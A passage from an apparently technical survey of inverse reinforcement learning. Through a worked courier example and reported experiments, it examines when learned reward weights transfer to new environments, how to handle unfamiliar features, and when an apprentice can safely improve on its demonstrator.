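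Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same restriction. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the apprentice's and builds the reward into the classifier, with one part that depends only on the state and a separate part that absorbs shaping. Researchers have had mixed results when they moved the learned reward to new environments. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the method itself is sound. They claim that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if

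rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy. They then use random matrix theory to ask how often large environments meet this condition. If the rows of P are random probability distributions, exactly one singular value of P − I is zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. The rank condition therefore holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this.

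The mathematics of random matrices doesn't establish the claim about transfer, because the condition isn't sufficient. The first environment in the two-state example meets it, since P − I has rank 1 there. The true reward and its reverse both depend only on the state and fit the demonstrator's behavior, but only the true reward leads to the right policy in the third environment. The condition is insufficient because P averages over the demonstrator's actions. The rank of P − I shows whether the demonstrator's movements eventually settle into a single region of states. A state-only reward is identifiable when different actions lead to different places, and averaging over actions removes that information.

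Zhang and colleagues also propose a practical change that doesn't depend on the theorem. They learn the reward with an algorithm that trains only on fresh experience from the current policy, because reusing old experience makes the updates noisier. In the new environment, they switch to an algorithm that reuses old experience and so needs less data. They report that rewards transfer much better with this combination in tests on mazes with different layouts and on a simulated four-legged robot with disabled or lengthened legs. Noisy training may well explain some of the earlier failures, but reducing the noise can't help a learner choose between two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

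### Choosing where to watch

If one environment isn't enough, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which others to request demonstrations in. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

The method tracks how much the demonstrations so far reveal about each direction in weight space. It can also calculate how much the best policy in any environment changes when the weights change. The next demonstration comes from the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the directions that are still poorly known. Because these calculations rely on the current estimate of the weights, the full version of the method first visits every available environment in turn as a warm-up.

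In the main experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were similar and others very different. Each method received 100 trajectories from a soft-optimal demonstrator. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 new environments and recorded its worst loss, averaged over 20 runs.

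| Method | Demonstrations from | Used in a new environment | Worst loss ×100, uniform | Worst loss ×100, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Several | Reward, re-optimized | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | Several | Reward, re-optimized | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | Several | Reward, re-optimized | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | Several | Reward, re-optimized | 3.32 | 16.52 |
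| Reward learning, fixed environment | One | Reward, re-optimized | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | One | Reward, re-optimized | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME (robust imitation) | Several | Same policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioral cloning | One | Same policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, the simplest reward-learning method, which re-optimizes the learned reward under the new dynamics, did worse on both kinds of set than simply copying the demonstrator's actions without adapting them. This is evidence against the claim that a reward transfers better than a policy. A copied policy ignores the change in dynamics, but a planner can exploit errors in the learned reward, as the courier's apprentice did when it walked through the gate without a parcel.

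With several environments the order reverses, and learning a reward does better than RIME, which trains one policy to cope with varied dynamics. Learning a reward by visiting each environment in turn gave a loss of 3.15 on the uniform sets, compared with 4.91 for RIME. On the mixed sets the losses were 19.59 and 24.47. Visiting the environments in turn therefore achieves nearly all of the improvement from 18.18 to 2.86, and selecting them adds little. Selection matters more on the mixed sets, where some environments provide mostly redundant information. It cut the loss there from 19.59 to 12.63.

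Generative adversarial imitation learning performed worst. Ho and Ermon designed it to match the demonstrator's behavior, and a classifier that can no longer distinguish the apprentice from the demonstrator may contain little information about the reward. This result is a reason not to reuse a reward that was meant only to guide imitation.

Villin and colleagues also tested the method on 49-cell mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes that were impossible to solve. These can be informative because a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random when walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, which shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another. The demonstrator in the first two-state environment also acted at random, but that was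 uninformative because its actions couldn't have made a difference.

### The part that more demonstrations can't remove

Villin and colleagues prove a bound that explains why a learner with one environment stops improving. After N demonstrated trajectories, the loss in a new environment P is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

d/N + g(P) · B².

In the first term, d grows with the number of directions that the available environments reveal. This term shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, which improves on the 1/√N rate in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee. The second term is a bias that doesn't depend on N. B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and g(P) measures how strongly the best policy in P depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals.

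In the courier example, more mornings in the old garden reduce the first term by improving the estimates of the walking weight and of the combined weight on parcel and gate, but they give no information about how that combined weight is split. Not knowing the split adds nothing to the loss if the apprentice will work in the garden with the footbridge. In the rearranged garden, the split determines the best choice, so the bias stays large until someone demonstrates in a garden that separates parcel from gate.

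The bound assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. If either assumption is wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behavior. This term is also a bias, but observing the demonstrator in more environments won't necessarily reduce it.

### Better estimates of an agreed reward

Hao and colleagues instead settle the ambiguity by assumption and study the errors that remain. The designer chooses an anchor, such as a known average reward for one action in each state, and this picks out one reward from all those that fit. For the courier, a similar assumption would be that passing a gate is worth nothing, which gives the true weights. If the designer assumed a gate was worth 0.25, the learner would value the parcel at only 0.25 too, and more data wouldn't correct the mistake.

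With the anchor in place, Hao and colleagues estimate the reward in the old environment and plan in the new one jointly, using reward-free data from the new environment. The obvious alternative, estimating the reward first and then planning with it, carries any error from the first step into the planning problem. They prove that solving the two problems together cancels the leading effect of one kind of error, the amount by which the fitted solution fails to satisfy the old environment's equations. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

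They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the old one in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. They had only 2,500 episodes of demonstrations from the old environment, compared with 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one.

| Temperature in the new environment | Squared error in state values: separate / joint | Regret: separate / joint |
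|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 / 6.74 | 0.171 / 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 / 6.33 | 0.0595 / 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 / 2.87 | 0.0554 / 0.0546 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in the state values by roughly 90% but reduced regret by only 1% to 4%, evidently because most of the error didn't change which treatments looked best. The improvement is large for predicting how well patients will do under a policy but small for finding a good policy. These results don't test whether the anchor was right.

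When the dynamics change, even an apprentice with perfect weights has to plan again. The feature expectations it stored for its old policies depend on the old dynamics, so it can't multiply them by the weights to find out which policy is now best. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid full replanning by training a network to predict feature totals for many combinations of rewards and dynamics. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the difference between the familiar dynamics and the new ones. On a grid, with the reward weights given, their method chose the right action 93.6% of the time for unfamiliar combinations, compared with 86.7% for a method that didn't allow for changing dynamics.

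### What larger tests would have to compare

The clearest evidence for learning rewards from several environments comes from simulations with 20 to 49 states, where the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator follows the assumed model exactly. A robot with a camera has no list of states, and the learner doesn't know the temperature parameter that describes how randomly the robot's human operator chooses actions. Zhang and colleagues' tests are closer to practice, but they cover only three pairs of mazes and two pairs of robot environments, too few to estimate how often a transferred reward fails.

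A more decisive experiment would use a large environment and human demonstrators, and give every method the same number of demonstrations from the same settings. It would include a reward learner and a single policy trained to cope with varied dynamics, both judged by the true reward in settings not used to train either. The policy is an important comparison because RIME already came close to the reward learners on Villin and colleagues' uniform sets. If the reward learner still did better at a larger scale, Ng and Russell's case for transferable rewards would be much stronger, but if the policy matched it, varied demonstrations would matter more than learned weights.

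Such an experiment would also have to deal with features that were not specified in advance. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, which would let them keep their method for choosing environments. But training a network only in the courier's old garden would not require it to represent parcels and gates separately, since the two always occur together there. If the network merged them into one feature, no choice of weights could separate them later. Varied environments may therefore be needed to learn the features as well as the weights.

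## What demonstrations say about new states, features and starting points

Even if every familiar action still leads where it used to, an apprentice can encounter states or features that appear in no demonstration, for example when a new path opens or the work starts somewhere else. Whether unknown reward weights then do harm depends largely on why these states or features are missing from the demonstrations. The demonstrator may have chosen to avoid them, or may never have had the chance to encounter them.

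### Places the demonstrator avoided

Suppose the courier's garden had always had a shortcut through the flowerbed. A courier taking it would deliver the parcel, pass the gate and spend only 0.1 hours, but would trample the flowers, so the shortcut's features are (1, 1, 0.1, 1). Under w* the shortcut is worth 0.18 and the short route is worth 0.46, so the courier never takes the shortcut.

The courier's expected total for trampled flowers is therefore zero. Since the number trampled can't be negative, an apprentice that matches this total exactly must never trample any either. The flower weight is then multiplied by zero, so the apprentice's value is the same whether that weight is −0.3 or −300.

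An approximate match is less reassuring, because the remaining harm depends on the unknown weight. An apprentice that tramples flowers on 1% of mornings incurs an average penalty of 0.003 if the weight is −0.3, but 3 if it is −300. Abbeel and Ng exclude the second weight by assumption. A designer who worries about rare but severe harm could instead ban every feature that the demonstrator never triggered, and match the rest approximately. The argument also holds only if each feature keeps one sign, because visits to good and bad states could otherwise add up to zero.

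If a feature never appears in the demonstrations, the demonstrator isn't necessarily avoiding it. A courier who crosses the flowerbed on 2% of mornings has about a 13% chance of never crossing it in 100 observed mornings.

An apprentice that learns weights can infer only an upper limit on the flower weight from the avoided path. If h is again the weight on an hour's walking and f is the weight on flowers, the short route is at least as good as the shortcut when 0.2h ≥ 0.1h + f, or f ≤ 0.1h. If the apprentice knows that h is −0.2, it can conclude that f is at most −0.02. That limit is enough to keep it off the flowers here, but where crossing a flowerbed saves a full hour, an apprentice with f = −0.02 expects to gain 0.18 by crossing and actually loses 0.10.

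### Paths that open later

The flower weight was a flat direction in the original garden, so ŵ fits the demonstrations even though it gives flowers a weight of zero. If the shortcut opens after the courier has left, it is worth 0.48 under ŵ, compared with 0.46 for the short route. An apprentice that optimizes ŵ therefore takes the shortcut and earns 0.18, which is 0.28 less than it would have earned on the short route.

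Neither more mornings in the old garden nor better estimation would have helped. Hao and colleagues assume that both environments have the same states and that the old data cover the states the new policy visits. A newly added state breaks both assumptions, so their guarantee doesn't apply.

Feature matching handles this case better because, in effect, it avoids every new feature. The short route is still open and still matches the courier's feature totals exactly, while the shortcut would add flowers, which the courier's totals don't include. The apprentice therefore stays on the short route and earns 0.46 without knowing any weights.

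It does so even when the new feature is good. If the flowerbed were instead a customer who tips, with a weight of +0.3, the new path would be worth 0.78, and the matching apprentice would miss out on 0.32. This doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which is that the apprentice will earn what the demonstrator earned on the old routes, not what the demonstrator would earn in the new garden.

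To avoid a new feature, the apprentice also needs a familiar route to fall back on. Suppose the flowers spread across the short route, which is then worth 0.16, while the long route stays clear and is worth 0.38. No policy matches the courier any more. In the closest mixture, the apprentice takes the long route on 79% of mornings, takes the short one on 12% and stays at the depot on 9%, earning 0.32. If the designer records walking in minutes instead of hours, the apprentice takes the long route on only 18% of mornings in the closest mixture and earns 0.14. When a new feature is hard to avoid, the apprentice again needs at least a rough idea of the weights.

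### Averages over starting points

Feature expectations are averages over the starting distribution, so two policies with the same feature expectations can perform differently from a particular start. Suppose the courier starts equally often from depots A and B, each with a short route of 0.2 hours and a long one of 0.6. A demonstrator who knows the area around B less well walks the short route from A and the long one from B. An apprentice that does the reverse has the same average features, (1, 1, 0.4, 0), and the same average value, 0.42. But if every later trip starts at A, the apprentice earns 0.38, while the demonstrator would earn 0.46.

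This swap is possible only because the demonstrator did badly from B. If the demonstrator is optimal from every start, the apprentice can't do better at one start to make up for a loss at another. Let ρ(s) be the share of demonstrations that begin in state s. An average shortfall of at most ε then means that

Σₛ ρ(s) · loss(s) ≤ ε, with every loss(s) ≥ 0,

so the loss from any particular start is at most ε/ρ(s). With an exact match, the apprentice does as well as the demonstrator from every start that occurs in the demonstrations. With an approximate match, the limit is 100 times weaker for a start that makes up 1% of them. For a start that never occurs there is no limit.

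If the demonstrator isn't optimal, the designer can record each feature separately for each start. The same bound of ε/ρ(s) then holds, but the number of features grows with the number of starts, and so does the amount of data that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires.

### Caution about unfamiliar terrain

An apprentice that plans with learned weights could try to reproduce the matching apprentice's avoidance by acting cautiously where its weights are uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this idea. Its robot receives reward weights that a designer wrote for certain training environments, and later encounters terrain that the designer forgot, such as lava. The robot sees no demonstrations, so the work doesn't test feature matching.

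The robot treats the written weights w̃ as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that the designer chose them with probability proportional to

exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ contains the feature totals that w̃ would lead a robot to collect in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. If the training environments contain no lava, its total is zero whatever the designer writes. The lava weight drops out of the formula, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as they were at the start. The courier's apprentice is in the same position with the flowers.

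Maximizing expected reward would again amount to planning with the average weights, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible weight vectors and choose the path with the best worst case. Such a comparison needs a reference point, and in their preliminary tests the feature totals from training worked best. For a whole path ξ, the robot then solves

max over ξ of min over sampled w of w·(φ(ξ) − φ̃).

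Zahavy and colleagues write feature matching in almost this form, but they take the minimum over all weights up to a certain length instead of only those the robot treats as plausible. A cautious planner with no information about the weights would therefore do something close to feature matching.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the harder tests the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The cautious robot entered lava on far fewer runs than a robot that took the written weights literally. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into a known terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

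Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted only the runs that hit lava, so the results don't show how much reward the robot loses by being cautious. They acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". How much the courier's apprentice would lose by being cautious depends on which weights are plausible for the new feature.

| True weight on the new feature | Value of the shortcut | Loss from avoiding it | Loss from taking it |
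|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0 |

Avoiding the new feature is clearly worthwhile if it can only be neutral or bad, because doing so risks 0.02 to prevent a loss of 0.28. If the feature could equally well be good, avoiding it is about as risky as taking it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides of this trade-off with a method that learns from demonstrations and tracks its uncertainty. In a small grid with one unfamiliar tile, an apprentice that plans for the average plausible reward crosses the tile, because it expects a total reward of 8.0 by crossing and 5.2 by going around. A cautious apprentice, which subtracts two standard deviations from the average, values the crossing at only 2.7 and goes around.

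They also ran the method on 100 random 64-cell grids, with demonstrations that covered at most 25 cells. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. They compared the probabilities their method assigned to different rewards with those from a slower, nearly exact sampling method. The last column gives the average score over the worst tenth of the rewards that are plausible under the slower method, which is what the cautious planners are designed to maximize.

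| Source of beliefs | Planner | Score under true reward | Score in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower sampling method | Average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| Slower sampling method | Cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| New, faster method | Average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| New, faster method | Cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Caution raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2 points with the slower method and 0.7 with the faster one, but both gains were smaller than the standard errors. With the faster method, it also lowered the true score by about four points. Caution may have helped so little because these grids contain nothing as bad as lava. It probably matters more where unfamiliar things can do much more harm than familiar things do good.

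### Two features that always came together

The apprentice can be cautious only if it notices that something is new. That is harder when all the features are familiar but two of them stop occurring together, as the parcel and the gate did in the previous section. The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. These experiments don't test feature matching either, because the agents learned from the true reward, without a demonstrator.

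In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5%, and didn't seek it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the original experiment to explain the problem.

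*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behavior in training but not outside it. When the data can't separate two goals, the details of the learning system determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents in mazes containing 276 different pairs of objects, but found that shape usually mattered more than color. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after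 the agents had trained on a different goal. A designer therefore can't rely on the learner to pick the intended feature, though its choice may be predictable from its training.

More varied training is the obvious remedy, and sometimes a little extra variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

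More recent work suggests that a few examples often aren't enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training levels where the true goal and a wrong one call for different behavior. They prove that a policy can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be of this kind. In the third, 1% was enough.

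The same arithmetic applies to feature matching. Suppose that on 1% of mornings the courier finds a wall between the gate and the front door and delivers at the side door. On those mornings, an apprentice walks through the gate and then goes home. Its feature expectations differ from the courier's by only 0.014, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.02. If the wall later becomes permanent, the apprentice loses 0.46 every morning.

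Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduce the problem by searching for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and training on those more often. Their strongest version, which is given the best possible score for each level, worked even when the goals could be told apart in only one level in 100,000. A more practical version estimates that score from the agent's attempts, and in one game it did worse than ordinary training. All versions need the true reward in the selected levels. An apprentice doesn't have that, so the demonstrator would have to show it what to do there.

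### Asking the demonstrator

If the apprentice knows that the shortcut's new feature could have any weight from −0.3 to +0.3, no mixture of routes can bring its worst-case loss below 0.15. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that when such a loss is too high, the learner must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

For the courier, two demonstrations from well-chosen starting points would be enough. If crossing the flowerbed saves an hour and the courier still goes around, the flower weight is at most −0.2. If crossing saves two hours and the courier crosses, the weight is at least −0.4. The apprentice can choose where each demonstration starts, much as Villin and colleagues' learner chooses environments.

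In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) test a learner that requests demonstrations from the state expected to reveal most about the apprentice's possible mistakes. In a grid with mud, water and lava, whose penalties were unknown, it learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. An older method, which requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict, kept choosing a "jail" cell where all actions are equally useless, and learned nothing.

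It also helps to know where the apprentice will start. On grids with only two possible starts, a version that focuses on the states the apprentice is likely to visit made no serious mistakes after 50 questions, while less focused methods did worse. When every cell was an equally likely start, several methods did about equally well. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues also prove that the expected number of questions is finite, but their bound is far too loose for planning. For 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and the accuracy that the focused version reached in 50 questions, the bound is about nine trillion questions.

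These methods assume that the learner can list all the states in advance. A learner that can't must ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example of two untried actions, one of which leads to a good outcome forever and the other to a bad one. The agent can't work out which is which on its own, but a mentor can tell it. The paper also proves that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when mistakes are permanent.

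Their proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the agent can measure the similarity. The guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions that describe a state, n, increases. Over T steps, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one dimension that is T^0.75, but with ten it is T^0.95, hardly better than losing a fixed amount at every step. When no mentor is available, the agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) abstains if its situation is too unlike those it knows.

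An older experiment suggests that recognizing the unfamiliar is the hardest part. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help whenever it was unsure what to do. Help improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and an anomaly detector that watched the agent's observations did no better than random asking. Trinh and colleagues then trained a helper on the images from the test levels themselves, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The images therefore contained the information the agent needed, but its internal representation apparently didn't include the coin.

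### Matching against cautious planning

In the courier's garden, feature matching is safe with new features as long as an old route remains open, but it never benefits from a good new feature. A cautious planner that can ask questions could in principle avoid the bad features and use the good ones. It is still unclear whether it does so in practice, because none of these experiments compares such a planner with a feature matcher.

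A fair comparison would give the apprentice and the planner the same demonstrations, and count the planner's questions toward the data it is allowed. The tests would include hazards the demonstrator avoided, new features both good and bad, and starting points that were rare in the demonstrations. Researchers would report the loss from each starting point separately, and count missed benefits as well as harm. Both systems would also have to learn their features from images, because a hand-written list would already specify what the apprentice should notice.

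If the planner used the good features and hit no more hazards than the matcher, that would be a strong reason to learn weights even when familiar actions keep their old effects. If it hit more hazards, designers would do better to match the demonstrator and ask for new demonstrations whenever something changes. Both systems might also fail to react to the new features, like the agent that ran past the coin. In that case, better representations would matter more than the choice between planner and matcher.

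## Whether an apprentice can safely be optimized beyond its demonstrator

Suppose the garden stays the same, but the designer wants the apprentice to do better than the courier it watched. Feature matching can't achieve this. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". To do better, the apprentice has to deliberately move away from the courier's feature expectations, and whether that is safe depends on what the designer knows about the reward weights.

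### The worst case of leaving the match

Let μ be the feature expectations of a policy that the apprentice might switch to. If the true weights are w, its value will then differ from the demonstrator's by w·(μ − μE). For weights of length at most 1, the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the loss to ‖μ − μE‖₂. The loss can also be exactly that large, because the vector

w = −(μ − μE) / ‖μ − μE‖₂

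has length 1 and points directly against the switch. Therefore

min over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of w·(μ − μE) = −‖μ − μE‖₂,

which is zero only if μ = μE. If the designer knows nothing about the weights except a limit on their length, every departure from a perfect match could make the apprentice worse than the demonstrator, and a departure twice as long could do twice the harm.

The courier who tosses a coin between the short and long routes walks for 0.4 hours on average. An apprentice that always takes the short route walks for 0.2 hours and matches the courier on every other feature. Under the true weights, its reward is 0.04 higher than the courier's. But if the courier wanted only a long walk, with weights (0, 0, 1, 0), the apprentice's reward would be 0.2 lower.

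### A game with known signs

Designers may not know how much a collision matters compared with speed, but they usually know that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire use this knowledge by defining every feature so that more of it is better. The courier's features become parcels delivered, gates passed, *minus* hours walked, and *minus* flowers trampled. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The true weights, now (0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.3), happen to meet both conditions.

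Syed and Schapire then treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, an imaginary opponent chooses the weights, and the apprentice's score is its lead over the demonstrator. The game is zero-sum, because the opponent loses whatever the apprentice gains. Its value is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μE].

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. The apprentice can then optimize for the weights it sees. The best policy for any weights is at least as good as the demonstrator's, so v* is never negative.

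Reversing the order also shows when improvement can be guaranteed. Once the weights are fixed, the most the apprentice can gain over the demonstrator is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy. The opponent picks the weights that make this shortfall smallest. So v* is above zero only if the demonstrator is suboptimal under *every* allowed set of weights, which means the designer must already know enough to rule out that the demonstrator was optimal.

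When the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the opponent can put equal weight on each feature and its negative, which cancels all rewards. Every policy is then optimal, including the demonstrator's, and v* is zero. Any departure from the demonstrator's feature values makes at least one feature worse, so the apprentice is back to imitation. The designer can instead add negatives only for the doubtful features. With both "hours" and "minus hours" on the list, the apprentice has to match the courier's walking time but can still improve on deliveries.

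Even when the sign of every reward weight is known, v* is often zero. The opponent can put all the weight on a single feature, so the apprentice must beat the demonstrator on every feature to be sure of a gain. In the parcel example, no route delivers more parcels than the coin-tossing demonstrator does, so no gain is guaranteed. Still, always taking the short route is never worse than tossing the coin under any of the allowed weights, and it is 0.04 better under the true ones.

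### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The apprentice can't solve this game directly, because the number of deterministic policies is enormous. Syed and Schapire adapt an algorithm that Freund and Schapire designed for large games:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find an optimal policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Measure the policy's lead over the demonstrator on each feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power of that lead, where β is a fixed number below 1, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
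4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then choose one of the T policies at random at the start of each run.

The algorithm lowers the weight on features where the apprentice is ahead of the demonstrator and raises it where the apprentice is behind. In the coin-tosser example, the short route is best in the first round. The weight on walking then shrinks a little but never reaches zero, so the short route stays best in every round and the apprentice always takes it.

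Leaving out approximation errors, the mixture earns at least the demonstrator's value plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ 81 ln k / (2ε²(1 − γ)²) and m ≥ 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where k is the number of features and m the number of demonstrations. Rewards outside the features' span add a further error, as they do for Abbeel and Ng.

The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. This saves nothing in the earlier example with ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 1, where the formula gives about 9,300 rounds and the projection method's proof gives about 6,900. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about 28,000 rounds and the proof gives more than a million.

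Syed and Schapire also outline a method for an apprentice that doesn't know the transition dynamics. The apprentice estimates them from the demonstrations and assumes that any action the demonstrator rarely took leads to a worthless dead end. It can then improve on the demonstrator only by making better use of familiar actions.

### Three lessons in driving

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulator much like Abbeel and Ng's, with three features: avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. A "bad" demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. In a third test there was no demonstrator, so the algorithm looked for the policy with the best worst-case value.

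| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrated | Projection method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| | Off-road per second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
| | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| | Off-road per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| None | Speed | – | – | Medium |
| | Collisions per second | – | – | 0 |
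| | Off-road per second | – | – | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both demonstrators' faults, while the new method produced an apprentice with fewer than half the fast driver's collisions. The fast driver already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no apprentice could do better on either measure. This made v* zero, so the theorem did not guarantee the drop in collisions.

The other two tests ended with the same behavior, which suggests that the signs alone determined the behavior and the bad demonstrations had no effect. The fast demonstrations did have an effect, though not clearly a good one. An apprentice that must at least match a fast driver's speed keeps colliding every two seconds, whereas one with no demonstrator slows down and has no collisions. If collisions matter much more than speed, the second apprentice is better.

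The bad driver also shows that when the designer assumes the sign of every reward weight, the method treats any behavior that goes against those assumptions as a mistake and overrides it. This driver was trying to hit cars, so by the driver's own standards, an apprentice that avoids all collisions has failed. Few people would object in this case, but the method would treat a courier who enjoys walking the same way. If an hour's walk is really worth +0.2, the apprentice that always takes the short route scores 0.04 lower than the coin-tosser.

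### Mistakes or reasons

The frequencies of a demonstrator's choices could provide some of the missing knowledge. Consider a third courier, who takes the short route on 60% of mornings and the long one on 40%. A soft-optimal model explains this as a preference for the short route with some randomness. At a temperature of 1, the odds of short against long are exp(−0.4h), where h is the weight on an hour's walk. The observed odds are 1.5, so

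h = −ln(1.5) / 0.4 ≈ −1.01.

At a temperature of about 0.2, the same odds would give the true weight of −0.2.

In longer tasks, an action can also lead to better or worse choices later. Gleave and Toyer handle this with soft value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the task. It first gives each action a soft value Q, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. The soft value of a state is then

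V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

and the probability of action a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Ordinary value iteration would use the largest Q instead of this sum. Gleave and Toyer also prove that, for linear rewards, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same result as matching features. An apprentice that acts at the fitted temperature is therefore an imitator, and it goes short 60% of the time.

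Lowering the temperature after fitting makes the apprentice choose the favored route more often, so its feature averages no longer match the courier's. At temperature zero, it always takes the short route. Under the true weights, the courier earns 0.428 on average and the apprentice earns 0.46, which is 0.032 more. But suppose the long route passes a neighbor who needs a visit, and nobody listed visits as a feature. If each visit is worth 0.2, a long trip is worth 0.58 and the courier averages 0.508. The apprentice still earns 0.46, which is now 0.048 less than the courier.

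| Temperature after fitting | Share of short trips | Change if long trips were mistakes | Change if each long trip earned an extra 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | +0.007 | −0.011 |
| 0.25 | 84% | +0.019 | −0.028 |
| 0.1 | 98% | +0.031 | −0.046 |
| 0 | 100% | +0.032 | −0.048 |

The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so more of them wouldn't help. The outcome depends on whether the extra purpose is worth more than 0.08, the difference between the two routes under the listed features. If it is, the short trips were the mistakes, and lowering the temperature makes them more common.

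Matching doesn't always preserve the hidden benefit either. Suppose the neighbor needs a visit on only 40% of mornings, and the courier goes long on exactly those mornings. If the apprentice can't tell which mornings they are and goes long on a random 40%, it makes only two-fifths of the useful visits. It earns 0.46, the same as an apprentice that always goes short. To do as well as this courier, the apprentice needs to know on which mornings the neighbor needs a visit.

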